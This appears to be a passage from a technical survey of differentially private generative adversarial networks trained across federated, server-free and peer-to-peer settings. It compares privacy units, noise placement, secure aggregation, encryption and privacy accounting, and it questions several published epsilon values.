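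Yonetani and colleagues added no privacy noise, and adding it would bias the generator's feedback. If ten discriminators would give an image the same score but each score has a random error, the highest score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The generator would tend to follow whichever discriminator had the most favourable error. One client can also determine the feedback for an image on its own, so averaging does not hide its contribution.

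### Experiments with uneven data and noise together

Saleem and Fan, in *Private Data Synthesis from Decentralized Non-IID Data*, varied both ε and how unevenly the data was split. They divided four image datasets among ten parties in four ways. The parties had similar data, different amounts of data, only three classes each, or different proportions of each class.

Their method, DP-FedProx-GAN, modifies DP-FedAvg-GAN by adding a penalty to each party's discriminator loss:

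(μ/2) · ‖θ_D − θ_D^t‖²

Here θ_D^t is the shared discriminator's parameters at the start of round t, and μ sets the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the μ in FedGP). The penalty keeps local training from moving too far from the shared network.

DP-FedProx-GAN produced images of similar quality for all four divisions of the data and did better than DP-FedAvg-GAN on every dataset. On MNIST, images from the private methods generally got worse as the noise increased. Saleem and Fan also tested DP-GANs that each party trained alone. These did best when each party had only three classes and worst when all parties had the same mix, because a small dataset is easier to learn if it contains fewer kinds of image. FedGP showed a similar effect. With an average of 500 digits per client, its classifier accuracy was 83.3% when each client had two classes and 79.5% when every client had all ten.

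The federated method benefited most from having more parties. With 40 parties on MNIST, its inception score (higher is better) was about 7, compared with about 4 for the local methods.

The privacy behind these results was weak. By default, DP-FedProx-GAN had a user-level ε of 64.11, while the local DP-GANs had a record-level ε of 4.01. With ten parties and a sampling rate of 0.1, each federated round involved only one party, so its update was not hidden among others. In the algorithm, parties send clipped updates without noise and the server adds the noise afterwards, so they have to trust the server, even though one of the paper's captions says it may be untrusted.

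The two values of ε describe protection for different units, so Saleem and Fan compared the methods by how well membership inference attacks worked against them. At a given attack accuracy, the federated GAN produced the best images both when all parties had similar data and on a face dataset with 30 pictures of each of 1,000 people. Local DP-GANs offered a good balance between image quality and privacy on the simpler datasets when the data were uneven across parties.

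Splitting the data among parties also lowered quality. Without noise, and with similar data at all ten parties, the FID on CIFAR-10 was 30.1 for a GAN trained on pooled data, 56.4 for a federated GAN, and 80.2 for GANs that each party trained separately.

### Rare data at a single client

Noise makes unevenness worse because it hides rare kinds of record first, as it does in a centralised GAN. *ALIGN-FL* (2025) points out that these outliers are often the most privacy-sensitive data. They may also be why the participants are collaborating, if one hospital has seen a disease the others have not.

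Whether a private GAN can learn such a disease depends on the unit of privacy. Suppose that only one hospital has scans of it, and that a generator trained without that hospital would never produce them. If the guarantee covers whole hospitals, the definition says that

Pr[the trained generator can produce such scans] ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ.

The GAN must therefore almost always fail to learn the disease, whatever the training method. A better way of combining discriminators cannot change this.

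If the hospital has 500 scans of the disease, the GAN can still learn what they have in common under record-level privacy while hiding each individual scan, because removing any one leaves 499. But if all 500 come from one patient, patient-level privacy has the same limit as hospital-level privacy.

Each client can also have its own generator, so that one distribution doesn't have to fit all the data. Ponomareva and colleagues report that research on synthetic data for individual clients usually uses local differential privacy, while work on a single shared distribution usually assumes a trusted server. *FedHypeVAE* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026) trains a shared network that produces a separate generator for each client, clipping the network's gradients and adding noise to them. Its generators are variational autoencoders, not GANs.

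*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) has clients send sums of image features for each class instead of averaging their networks, and the server generates artificial data from the totals. The sums can be combined without loss even when clients hold different classes. The guarantee covers the content of each record but not its class label, which is treated as public. This would be a serious gap if the label were a diagnosis.

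### Comparison of the schemes

The table gives the published values of ε, except where it notes a recalculation.

| Scheme | Where noise enters | Protected unit | ε | Data | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-FedAvg-GAN | Average discriminator update, at the server | User | 9.99 million in the image simulation | Federated EMNIST | Trusted server |
| GS-WGAN, centralised | Gradient for each generated image | Record | 10; about 390 by a simple recount | MNIST | Trusted data holder |
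| GS-WGAN, federated | Gradient for each generated image, at the client | User | 599 | Federated EMNIST | No trusted server, but almost no protection at this ε |
| FedGP | None | Typical record, on average | None; μ of 0.0009–0.0117 | MNIST, faces | Secure protocol for averaging; no bound against clients |
| Decentralised privGAN | None | No formal unit | None | MNIST | The other data owner |
| DP-FedProx-GAN | Average discriminator update, at the server | User (a whole party) | 64.11 by default | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, faces | Trusted server |
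| Local DP-GANs | Each party's discriminator gradients | Record | 4.01 by default | Same as DP-FedProx-GAN | No other party |
| iGRAIL | Critic in the method, classifier in the experiments | Record | 3.6–124.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Four health tables | No trusted server if the critic has noise; otherwise the averaging service and other hospitals |

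## Can the clients do without a trusted server?

In DP-FedAvg-GAN and DP-FedProx-GAN, the server sees every client's update before adding noise. Clients who do not want to trust the server have three options. They can each add enough noise to hide their own updates. They can each add a little noise and use cryptography to show the server only the sum. Or they can add noise to their data once and let the server train a GAN on the noisy copies. A server still coordinates the work in each case, but the clients assume it will try to learn what it can.

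### Noise added by each client

Local differential privacy protects a client even if the server and every other client act maliciously, as *Efficient Differentially Private Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2021) points out. The drawback is that it requires a lot of noise.

In the DP-FedAvg-GAN example, with S = 0.1 and z = 1, a trusted server needs 1,000 clients per round to keep the noise in the average update at 0.0001. If each of m clients adds its own noise instead, the noise in the average is zS/√m, so reaching 0.0001 takes a million clients per round.

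Even a million is too few, because the local definition is stricter. It compares any two updates a client could have sent, and these can differ by 2S. Each client therefore has to add noise of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and m rises to 4 million, but the app in the example had only 2 million users.

Privacy loss also accumulates over repeated rounds. With z = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, each client's ε is about 5.4 after a single round. If the same 4 million people took part in all 1,000 rounds, each person's total ε would be about 660. For each person to take part only once, the app would need 4 billion users.

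Local noise can hide signals even in tasks much simpler than training a GAN. A Google telemetry system with local differential privacy collected billions of reports but missed a signal common to a million users, according to *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy.

Among GANs, the federated version of GS-WGAN relies on local noise, and its ε was 599.

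### Small shares of noise and a hidden sum

Secure aggregation lets clients use much less noise, because the server never sees an individual update. It relies on masks, which are random numbers that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients hold the values 12 and 30 and work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. They secretly agree on the mask 85. The first client adds it and sends 97. The second subtracts it, gets −55, and sends 45. Each number looks random on its own, but the server adds them to get 142 and keeps the last two digits, which give the correct total of 42.

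*The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) combines this protocol with noise. One round works as follows.

1. Each client clips its update and applies a random rotation that the server also knows. The rotation spreads large values evenly over the parameters.
2. The client rescales the values and rounds them to whole numbers at random. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with a probability of 30% and 42 otherwise, so the rounding errors average out.
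3. The client adds a small amount of whole-number noise to each value.
4. The client masks the result and sends it to the server.
5. The server adds up the messages. The masks cancel and leave the sum of the updates plus the sum of the noise.
6. The server reverses the rotation and the rescaling, then updates the model.

In the running example, each of the 1,000 clients adds noise of 0.1/√1,000, or about 0.0032. The noise is then 0.1 in the sum and 0.0001 in the average, the same as with a trusted server. Each client's own noise is far too small to hide its update, so the guarantee also depends on the masks.

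The noise must be in whole numbers because the masks are. A mask hides a value completely only if every possible result is equally likely, which is possible with whole numbers modulo some limit but not with arbitrary decimals. If clients add Gaussian noise and then round, the standard proof for Gaussian noise no longer applies, because the sum of the rounded values can differ from the rounded sum. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) listed privacy accounting for whole-number noise as an important open problem.

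Kairouz and colleagues used noise from the discrete Gaussian, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The sum of several such noise values does not exactly follow a discrete Gaussian, but they proved that the difference is tiny. When two clients each add noise with a variance of 3, the probability of any total differs from that under a true discrete Gaussian by a factor of at most about 1 + 10⁻¹².

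Rounding can also make an update slightly longer than the clipping bound. This effect grows with the number of parameters, so a large network needs a finer grid and more bits per value. In their experiments, training with 16 bits per value was nearly as accurate as training with a trusted server. At that precision, each client would send about 3.4 MB per round for Bie and colleagues' discriminator, which has 1.72 million parameters, not counting the protocol's overhead.

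### Dropouts and collusion

If a client loses its connection after the clients have fixed their shares of the noise, its share is missing from the sum. When 200 of 1,000 clients drop out, the standard deviation of the remaining noise is √0.8, or 89%, of the planned value.

In *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022) measured the effect of client dropout on image classifiers. They simulated 100 clients whose availability followed records from real phones, and picked 16 for each round. They planned for a privacy budget of ε = 6, but training used 8.6 on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on CIFAR-100. When they stopped training once the budget ran out, the classifiers were 19–29% less accurate than those trained without privacy.

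Clients can instead add extra noise in advance. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a cautious version, in which the noise is sufficient even if only the minimum number of clients finish the round. If most clients finish, the model receives more noise than it needs. Jiang and colleagues found that planning for half of the clients to drop out worked well on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by 16% on CIFAR-100.

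Their own solution removes the excess noise afterwards. Each client builds its extra noise from separate pieces, each generated from a short random seed. Once the server knows which clients have dropped out, the remaining clients send it the seeds of the pieces no longer needed. The server regenerates those pieces and subtracts them. A seed takes about 20 bytes, while the noise contains as many numbers as the network has parameters. The method repairs the privacy guarantee, but secure aggregation remains slow. The original protocol took up 86–91% of the training time in their tests.

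Collusion has a similar effect to dropouts, because a colluding client can reveal its noise to the server, which can then subtract it. The bound of Kairouz and colleagues therefore counts only trustworthy clients. If half of 1,000 clients collude, the others still supply 71% of the planned noise. If nine of ten hospitals collude, the last one supplies only 32%. To be safe against nine colluders, every hospital would have to add the full amount itself, as it would with local noise.

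The server could also invent clients, group one real client with them, and subtract all the noise except that client's small share. Jiang and colleagues prevent this with digital signatures that let clients check one another's identities. The clients then have to trust the system that issues those identities, and enough of the other clients, instead of the server.

### Would this work for a GAN?

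No published GAN seems to have been trained with both distributed noise and secure aggregation. *Federated Generative Privacy* comes closest. Its FedGP clients send their generator updates through a secure protocol but add no noise. The technology is mature enough to try. Capano and colleagues report that Google uses masked, noisy updates for next-word prediction on its phone keyboard, and that Apple combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes people often photograph.

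DP-FedAvg-GAN would be a natural candidate for running without a trusted server, because its server needs only the sum of the discriminator updates and can train the generator from the result. If each of 1,000 rounds uses 1,000 of 250,000 eligible users, a phone takes part four times on average. The server knows who takes part, so random selection gives no protection against it. At z = 1, we estimate that taking part in four rounds gives an ε of about 12 at δ = 4 × 10⁻⁸, compared with about 2 when a trusted server selects users independently and keeps the selection secret.

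A larger app, with 500,000 users, 2,000 of them per round and z = 2, could lower ε to about 5.7 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ while keeping the noise in the average at 0.0001. Each phone would have to refuse to take part a fifth time. The estimate also assumes no dropouts or collusion, and it compares a person's update with an empty one. Comparing it with another non-empty update would double the sensitivity.

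A per-user ε of 5.7 without a trusted server would be a meaningful bound. But the experiment behind these settings produced only rough images of characters, and nobody has tested whether GAN training stays stable when the updates are rounded.

### PP-FedGAN: encryption with noise

Ghavamipour and colleagues combined cryptography with differential privacy in a GAN. Their system, PP-FedGAN, uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

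1. A separate key server creates a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. It gives both to every client, but gives the averaging server only the public key.
2. Each client trains its discriminator with DP-SGD and then trains its generator against that discriminator.
3. The client encrypts both networks and sends them to the averaging server.
4. When enough clients have replied, the server averages the encrypted parameters and returns the result.
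5. The clients decrypt the average and start the next round.

In a test with four clients, a round took each client 26 seconds without protection. Encryption added about 10 seconds and DP-SGD about 52, and a round with both took 89 seconds. The server needed another 115 seconds. The detailed timings show that this overhead applies to every round, although the paper's abstract gives it as the total for the whole of training. Ten rounds took 2,096 seconds with both protections and 261 without either.

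Encryption also increased the size of the discriminator from 0.4 MB and the generator from 1.2 MB to about 708 MB each, so a client uploaded roughly 1.4 GB per round. The two encrypted files were almost the same size even though the generator has nearly three times as many parameters. This suggests that most of the size is fixed overhead, which a better implementation might reduce.

The reported privacy guarantee covers single images, with ε between 1.3 and 8.49 at δ = 10⁻⁴. These values look too low for the stated settings. With 6,000 images per client, batches of 128, a noise multiplier of 1 and 20 passes through the data, a standard privacy accountant gives an ε of about 3.9. The paper reports 1.39 for MNIST and 1.3 for FashionMNIST. Those two values would fit only one or two passes.

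In PP-FedGAN, encryption does not reduce the noise. Each client adds all the noise needed for record-level privacy during local training, so its networks would have the same guarantee if it sent them unencrypted. Encryption does hide facts that record-level privacy does not protect, such as which diseases a hospital mostly treats. However, all the clients hold the same private key, so a client that colludes with the server can decrypt everyone's networks.

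Encryption also does nothing to limit what the finished generator reveals. Suppose that ten hospitals encrypt every message perfectly but add no noise. If the generator memorises a patient's scan, anyone who receives the generator can still produce a near-copy of it. The hospitals themselves also decrypt a new average in every round, and could use it to attack one another. Only the noise limits these leaks, and it affected the images in PP-FedGAN as it does in other private GANs. When the noise multiplier rose from 0.1 to 2, the Fréchet inception distance on MNIST rose from 2.3 to 73.7. (These scores use features from a digit classifier instead of the usual network, so they are not comparable with those of other studies.)

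### Training a GAN on noisy data

A person can also add noise to their data once, before training, and send only the noisy copy. Because post-processing doesn't weaken differential privacy, the server can then train for any number of rounds and try any number of settings without further privacy loss. If each person contributes one record, the guarantee is user-level.

An ordinary GAN trained on noisy images learns to produce noisy images. *Training Generative Models from Privatized Data via Entropic Optimal Transport* (Reshetova, Chen and Özgür, 2023) presents a training objective that instead recovers the distribution of the original data, without recovering any person's original record.

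Their method modifies the Wasserstein distance. Let X be a generated record and Y a noisy one. A transport plan π pairs generated records with noisy ones, and a cost c(X, Y) measures how badly a pair matches. The new objective adds a second term:

min over π:  E[c(X, Y)] + I(X; Y)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is high if the plan ties each generated record to particular noisy ones, and zero if the pairing is random. Adding this term is called entropic regularisation.

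The cost has to match the noise. If p(y | x) is the probability density of the noisy record y when the true record is x, the cost is

c(x, y) = −log p(y | x).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this is the squared distance between x and y divided by 2σ², plus a constant. With this choice, the objective can be rearranged into

h(Y) + min over π:  E[KL(π(· | X) ‖ p(· | X))].

The first term, h(Y), is the entropy of the noisy data, which the generator cannot change. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. This term is zero when the plan spreads each generated record over the noisy data exactly as the privacy noise would, which is possible only if adding the noise to the generator's output reproduces the distribution of the noisy data. The best generator therefore produces clean records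 that would look like the collected data once the same noise was added.

A simple case shows why the mutual information term is needed. Suppose every true record is the same point, so the noisy data form a cloud around it. Under the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the best generator reproduces the whole cloud, because each generated point can then match a noisy point exactly. But this exact pairing makes the mutual information infinite. A generator that always outputs the central point has zero mutual information and a moderate matching cost, which gives the lowest possible total.

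### When the recovery works

The theorem mainly requires that the generator can produce the true distribution and that the noise does not make two different distributions look identical. Gaussian and Laplace noise both meet the second requirement. (Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and gives a guarantee with δ = 0.) The theorem also assumes that the server knows the distribution of the noisy data exactly, which would take infinitely many records.

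Reshetova and colleagues proved that the expected excess in the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The rate for ordinary Wasserstein GANs gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows, which the regularisation avoids. The result holds only under limits on the data and the generator, and it also has two weaknesses in practice.

The rate applies to the objective and to how closely the generated and true data match after both have received noise, not directly to the quality of the generated records. Heavy noise can make sharp and blurred images look almost the same, so a small difference after the noise can hide a large one before it.

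The second is the size of the constant. For Laplace noise of scale b on d pixels with values from −D to D, the bound on the excess is

4b · e^(4dD/b) / √n.

Privacy requires a noise scale of b = 2dD/ε, which makes the exponential factor e^(2ε). Reshetova and colleagues used an ε of 196 in one of their image experiments, which gives a factor of e^392, so the bound is too loose to be useful there. They believe a better proof could reduce the dependence on ε.

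### Is ε small enough for images?

Reshetova and colleagues tested the method on simple two-dimensional shapes and two sets of small greyscale images. In some image experiments, they first clipped each image, which limits how much two images can differ and so reduces the noise needed for a given ε.

| Data | Noise | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-circle, 400,000 points | Laplace or Gaussian | 5 | Shape recovered |
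| MNIST, not clipped | Laplace | 196 | Imperfect digits |
| MNIST, not clipped | Gaussian | 35 | Imperfect digits |
| MNIST, clipped | Laplace | 25–35 | Recognisable digits |
| MNIST, clipped | Gaussian | 25–30 | Recognisable digits |
| FashionMNIST, not clipped | Laplace | 224 | Clothing, still noisy |
| FashionMNIST, clipped | Laplace | 79–100 | Clothing |
| FashionMNIST, clipped | Gaussian | 25–35 | Clothing |

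The experiments support the theory. Without the regularisation, the GAN reproduced the noisy cloud instead of the half-circle. On MNIST, two standard methods for denoising individual images failed, while the GAN trained on the same noisy images produced digits. For a further MNIST experiment, the paper reports an ε of 97, but the stated noise scale of 3 corresponds to about 523.

The half-circle result also has a reasonable privacy bound. Someone who sees only the finished generator cannot tell which noisy point came from whom, and Reshetova and colleagues calculate that this reduces ε from 5 to 0.353 against such an observer. The reduction requires far more people than e^ε, so it works for 400,000 people at ε = 5, where e^ε is about 148, but not for 60,000 images at ε = 25, where e^ε is about 72 billion.

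The ε values used for images are too large. Reshetova and colleagues themselves call them "rather large", and found that a smaller ε left the generated images noisy or badly eroded. An ε of 25 lets an observer's odds rise by a factor of up to 72 billion.

This somewhat overstates the danger, because a local ε applies to the two most different images a person could have sent. In the Gaussian experiment on FashionMNIST at ε = 25, the effective ε is about 10 for two images half the maximum distance apart, and about 4 for two images a quarter of the maximum distance apart. An observer may therefore be unable to tell one shirt from a similar one, but the guarantee is weakest for unusual images, whose owners may need it most.

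More data would help, but the method would need a lot of it. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the paper's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 163 for each pixel of a clipped image, while the pixels range from −1 to 1. Averaging 60,000 such images would leave an error of about 0.67 in every pixel. Reducing that error to 0.1 would take about 2.7 million people and would produce only a single average image, not a generator. The noise is so large because it has to hide every pixel at once, so the method is better suited to records with only a few values, such as a short medical questionnaire, than to scans.

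## Can private GANs be trained with no server at all?

Local noise and secure aggregation remove the need to trust a server, but a server still runs every training round. Peer-to-peer training removes the server by having each client average its copy of the model with its neighbours' copies. Researchers have trained GANs this way without privacy noise and have proved privacy bounds for other models trained peer-to-peer, but no published system seems to train a GAN this way with a proven privacy bound.

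### Averaging with neighbours

Suppose four clients, A, B, C and D, form a ring, so each has two neighbours. Each client holds one number, which represents one parameter of its model. In every round, each client replaces its number with the average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. The mixing matrix W lists the weights used in these averages. A's row is (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), where the third entry is 0 because A is not connected to C.

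If A starts with 36 and the others with 0, the numbers change as follows.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8 | 9.3 |

The true average is 9, and every round brings the clients three times closer to it. Larger rings are much slower. In *A Decentralized Parallel Algorithm for Training Generative Adversarial Nets*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) give the factor by which disagreement shrinks on a ring of M clients as

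ρ = 1/3 + (2/3) · cos(2π/M).

With 16 clients, ρ is about 0.95, so it can take 13 rounds to halve the disagreement. With 100 clients, it can take more than 500 rounds. Choosing two random partners in each round is much faster, but then every client must be able to contact every other.

### Training a GAN on a ring

Liu and colleagues treat the generator and discriminator as one list of parameters, and each machine holds a copy of both. At every step, each machine does three things.

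1. It computes gradients for both networks on a small batch of data.
2. It averages its parameters with its neighbours' t times.
3. It updates both networks at once, the generator to lower the score and the discriminator to raise it.

On a single machine, with g for the combined gradient, η for the step size and x for the parameters, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 2η·g(xₖ) + η·g(xₖ₋₁).

Each update subtracts twice the current gradient and adds back the previous one. This anticipates the other network's next update and so dampens the oscillations that GANs are prone to.

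Liu and colleagues proved that the averaged parameters approach a point where the gradient is close to zero. The proof assumes that gradients are bounded and change smoothly, and that the random error from using small batches averages out to zero. It also assumes that some solution x* exists for which

⟨g(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 at every x,

so that the gradient never points the wrong way, wherever training has got to. This is a strong assumption for a GAN. Liu and colleagues support it by citing earlier theory that also assumes it and evidence from ordinary neural networks. Convergence is also slow in theory. Halving the target for the gradient's length takes 16 times as many machines, each running for 256 times as many steps.

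The experiments went much better than the theory suggests. Liu and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on CIFAR-10 and a larger GAN on ImageNet, using 16 GPUs. For the same number of passes through the data, the ring matched the inception score of a version that averaged all 16 copies at every step. Using random partners gave a higher score. Both peer-to-peer versions also ran faster, especially when the network was slow to deliver messages.

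These runs used an adaptive optimiser that the theorem does not cover, and machines on the ring averaged with their neighbours only once per step. If the gradient bound is about as large as the batch error, the theorem requires about 80 rounds of averaging per step on a ring of 16. The proof therefore does not explain the results, though they are still good evidence that peer-to-peer GAN training can work.

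The setting was also closer to a data centre than to a group of hospitals. The theory assumes that all machines draw from the same distribution, and each machine in the ImageNet experiment sent 315 MB to each of two neighbours at every step. The machines added no privacy noise, but Liu and colleagues wrote that such algorithms "naturally preserve users' privacy" because nobody collects all the data and each machine communicates only with neighbours it trusts.

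### What a neighbour can see

In the example above, B and D receive A's number, 36, unchanged. In federated averaging, the server would have seen the 36, but B and D would have received only the average, 9. Removing the server therefore removes one party that sees individual models, but lets every client see some of them.

In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) studied image classifiers trained without a server. They found that a curious client could tell which records were in its neighbours' training data more accurately than a curious participant in federated learning could.

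First, until the copies agree, each client's model mainly reflects its own data and that of nearby clients. In a chain of five clients, the last client's update reaches the first with a weight of only 1/54, whereas a server would give it 1/5. When a few people's data dominate a model, it reveals more about them. This leak occurred even when the models, taken together, had not overfitted, and it disappeared once all the copies agreed.

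Second, a client with several neighbours can compare their models and partly separate one neighbour's contribution from the rest. In some networks it can work out a neighbour's exact gradient, just as a federated server can when it reads individual updates. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct recognisable CIFAR-10 images from a batch of 16. Liu and colleagues also used batches of 16 images on each of their 16 processors, although reconstructing images from a GAN's updates may be harder.

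With more connections, the copies agree sooner, but each client also sees more individual models. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that, with the protections then available, private peer-to-peer training would need every client to connect to every other, which removes its practical advantages. They also pointed out that clients can rule out a curious neighbour only by assuming that all their neighbours are honest.

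*Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) disputes their conclusion. It studies a different family of methods, in which each client solves its own problem under the constraint that neighbouring models must agree. An attacker then learns sums of gradients across the network and the changes in a client's gradients between rounds, instead of individual gradients. The paper proves that this leaks no more than sending individual gradients to a server.

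Both results can be right, but Pasquini and colleagues' warning is more relevant here because they tested plain averaging with neighbours, which is also how Liu and colleagues trained their GANs. The 2024 result is also a weak guarantee, because leaking no more than unprotected gradients can still mean leaking a lot.

### Whose view does the bound cover?

The strictest approach, local differential privacy, assumes that the attacker sees every message on the network, so it needs the most noise. Secure aggregation reduces the noise but does not fit easily into peer-to-peer training. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggested a third approach, in which the privacy analysis accounts for the fact that no single client sees every message.

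Pairwise network privacy does this. Let Vⱼ be everything that client j receives during training, and let X and X′ be two datasets that differ only in client i's data. The definition requires

Pr[Vⱼ(X) ∈ O] ≤ e^εᵢⱼ · Pr[Vⱼ(X′) ∈ O] + δ

for every set O of possible views. Each pair of clients has its own ε. A hospital might have an ε of 8 against the hospital next to it and an ε of 0.5 against one on the far side of the network, so a single published figure means little unless it is the largest.

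The bound also assumes that clients don't share what they see. If two of them pool their messages, or an eavesdropper taps several connections, the attacker sees more than the bound covers. Publishing the finished generator releases one more result, and the privacy loss from that release must be calculated separately.

A third definition, secret-based local privacy, also assumes that the attacker sees all the messages, but that some pairs of clients share random numbers the attacker does not know. Each pair can use these numbers to add noise that cancels between them.

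### Keeping the whole error curve

All these bounds must be added up over many rounds, and a loose total makes clients add more noise than they need. *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tightens the calculation by describing the attacker's error rates directly.

Suppose an attacker is trying to decide whether a client's data were used. For each false alarm rate α, a function f(α) gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections. An ε with its δ fixes only two straight-line limits on this trade-off, whereas f keeps the whole curve. For Gaussian noise, the curve is

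f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and μ is the largest change the data can cause divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With μ = 1, an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms misses at least 74% of the true cases.

Li and colleagues apply this to a single model that wanders from client to client.

1. The client holding the model trains it for K steps on its own data, adding noise to every gradient.
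2. It sends the model to a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. The neighbour does the same, and so on for T moves.

A client's contribution may pass through many hands before a particular other client sees it, and everyone on the way adds more noise. If the training loss is convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl, and K = 1, a contribution first seen after t moves has

μ = Δ / (σ√(t + 1)),

where Δ is the largest change and σ the noise at each step. After one move, μ is 0.71·Δ/σ, and after 99 moves it is a tenth of Δ/σ. This proof does not work for neural networks, because later training steps can amplify a small difference instead of shrinking it. For those, Li and colleagues use a more conservative calculation that still takes credit for the chance that the model never reaches the other client.

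They tested the method on a small neural network that classifies MNIST digits, with δ = 10⁻⁵. In a complete graph, any client can pass the model to any other. An expander graph has few connections but still spreads information quickly. The table shows accuracy under three ways of calculating the noise for the same ε.

| Graph | ε | Rényi accounting | Rényi, exact arrival times | f-differential privacy |
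|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 86.7% | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Complete | 5 | 81.3% | 85.2% | 86.9% |
| Expander | 10 | 79.7% | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Expander | 5 | 64.7% | 70.6% | 79.2% |

On the expander graph at ε = 5, better privacy accounting alone raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. But these values of ε describe only what one particular client could learn about one other client, so other pairs on the graph may have less protection.

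The theorem also gives a loose bound on how often each client receives the model. With 256 clients and 2,560 moves, each client receives it ten times on average. On a complete graph, the theorem's upper bound on the chance that a given client receives it more than 20 times is 92%, while the actual chance is about 0.2%. Clients could avoid the problem by agreeing on a maximum number of visits to each client.

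### Noise that cancels between neighbours

Li and colleagues also analyse DecoR, an earlier method by Allouah and colleagues that uses shared secrets. Each pair of neighbours agrees on a random number in every round. One adds it to its gradient and the other subtracts it. Each client also adds a smaller amount of independent noise, which does not cancel. With n clients, of whom q collude, the privacy of a single round is

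μ = Δ · √[ 1/((n − q)σ²) + (1 − 1/(n − q)) / (σ² + λσ_s²) ].

Here σ is the independent noise, σ_s is the shared noise, and λ measures how well connected the network is. Suppose 16 clients take part and none collude. Without shared noise, μ is Δ/σ. With a lot of shared noise, μ falls to Δ/(4σ), so each client needs only a quarter as much independent noise for the same protection. Secure aggregation would give the same saving.

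However, the shared noise cancels only in the average over the whole network. A client on a ring averages with just two others, so its copy carries leftover noise until further rounds of averaging remove it. A classifier may tolerate this, but a GAN's generator would be learning from a discriminator whose parameters still contain that noise. The protection also depends on who colludes, because a client's two neighbours on a ring together hold all its shared secrets and can subtract all the shared noise, leaving only the independent part.

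Li and colleagues tested this method with 16 clients on a ring and a grid, again without a GAN. For logistic regression, their accounting gave better results than DecoR's original analysis at every ε they tried, from 3 to 10.

*Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (2025) proposes one calculation for all these kinds of attacker. It writes all of training as a single matrix multiplication, with one matrix for what the attacker can observe and another for how noise affects the models. The two matrices are the same when training uses a central server.

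### DPMixSGD

The accounting methods above were developed for training that only minimises a loss. DPMixSGD, Quan and colleagues' algorithm, is designed for min-max problems, in which training adjusts one set of parameters, x, to lower a score and another set, y, to raise it. In a GAN, x would be the generator's parameters and y the discriminator's. Each round has five steps.

1. Each client draws a small batch z and computes gradients for x and y.
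2. It combines them with earlier gradients to reduce the random error from small batches.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the results and sends them to its neighbours.
4. It uses its neighbours' noisy gradients to estimate the average gradient across the network.
5. It updates x and y in opposite directions and averages both with its neighbours' copies.

For x, the combined gradient in step 2 is

gₜ = ∇F(xₜ, yₜ; z) + (1 − β) · (gₜ₋₁ − ∇F(xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁; z)),

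where β is between 0 and 1. The client evaluates the same batch at the old and new parameters. If the batch happens to be unusual, it distorts both gradients in a similar way, and much of the distortion cancels.

By the convergence theorem, the gradient becomes small, apart from a remainder proportional to σ²d, where d is the number of parameters. Training for longer does not remove this remainder. The simple models that Quan and colleagues tested have a small d, but GANs have far more parameters.

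Quan and colleagues tested DPMixSGD on robust logistic regression with 5 to 20 clients. In this problem, x is a classifier and y gives extra weight to the clients it serves worst, so y has only one entry per client. They measured performance by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. With five clients, DPMixSGD scored 0.81 on one set of tabular data, compared with 0.75 for the same kind of method without noise. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.59, compared with 0.66. Noise probably did not improve the first result, so differences of this size on the tabular data may be due to chance or tuning. They did not test a GAN, but they also trained small neural classifiers and showed that noise with σ = 1 stopped a gradient inversion attack from recovering recognisable images.

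### Does the privacy theorem protect against neighbours?

The privacy theorem has a weakness for any peer-to-peer use. Its proof covers the average of all the clients' parameters, where the clients' combined noise hides each record, but a neighbour receives one client's noisy gradient. With ten clients, that gradient has only about a third of the noise the proof relies on, relative to the effect of one record. The calculation would suit a system that reveals only the sum, such as one using secure aggregation.

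The required noise also grows quickly with the number of rounds T. Apart from a constant factor, the theorem gives

σ = L · √[ (8T(T + 1)(2T + 1)/3 + 4T) · ln(1/δ) ] / (2ε√m),

where L is the largest possible gradient. For ten clients, 1,000 rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 39,000 times L. In ordinary private training, the noise grows with the square root of T, but here it grows with T^1.5.

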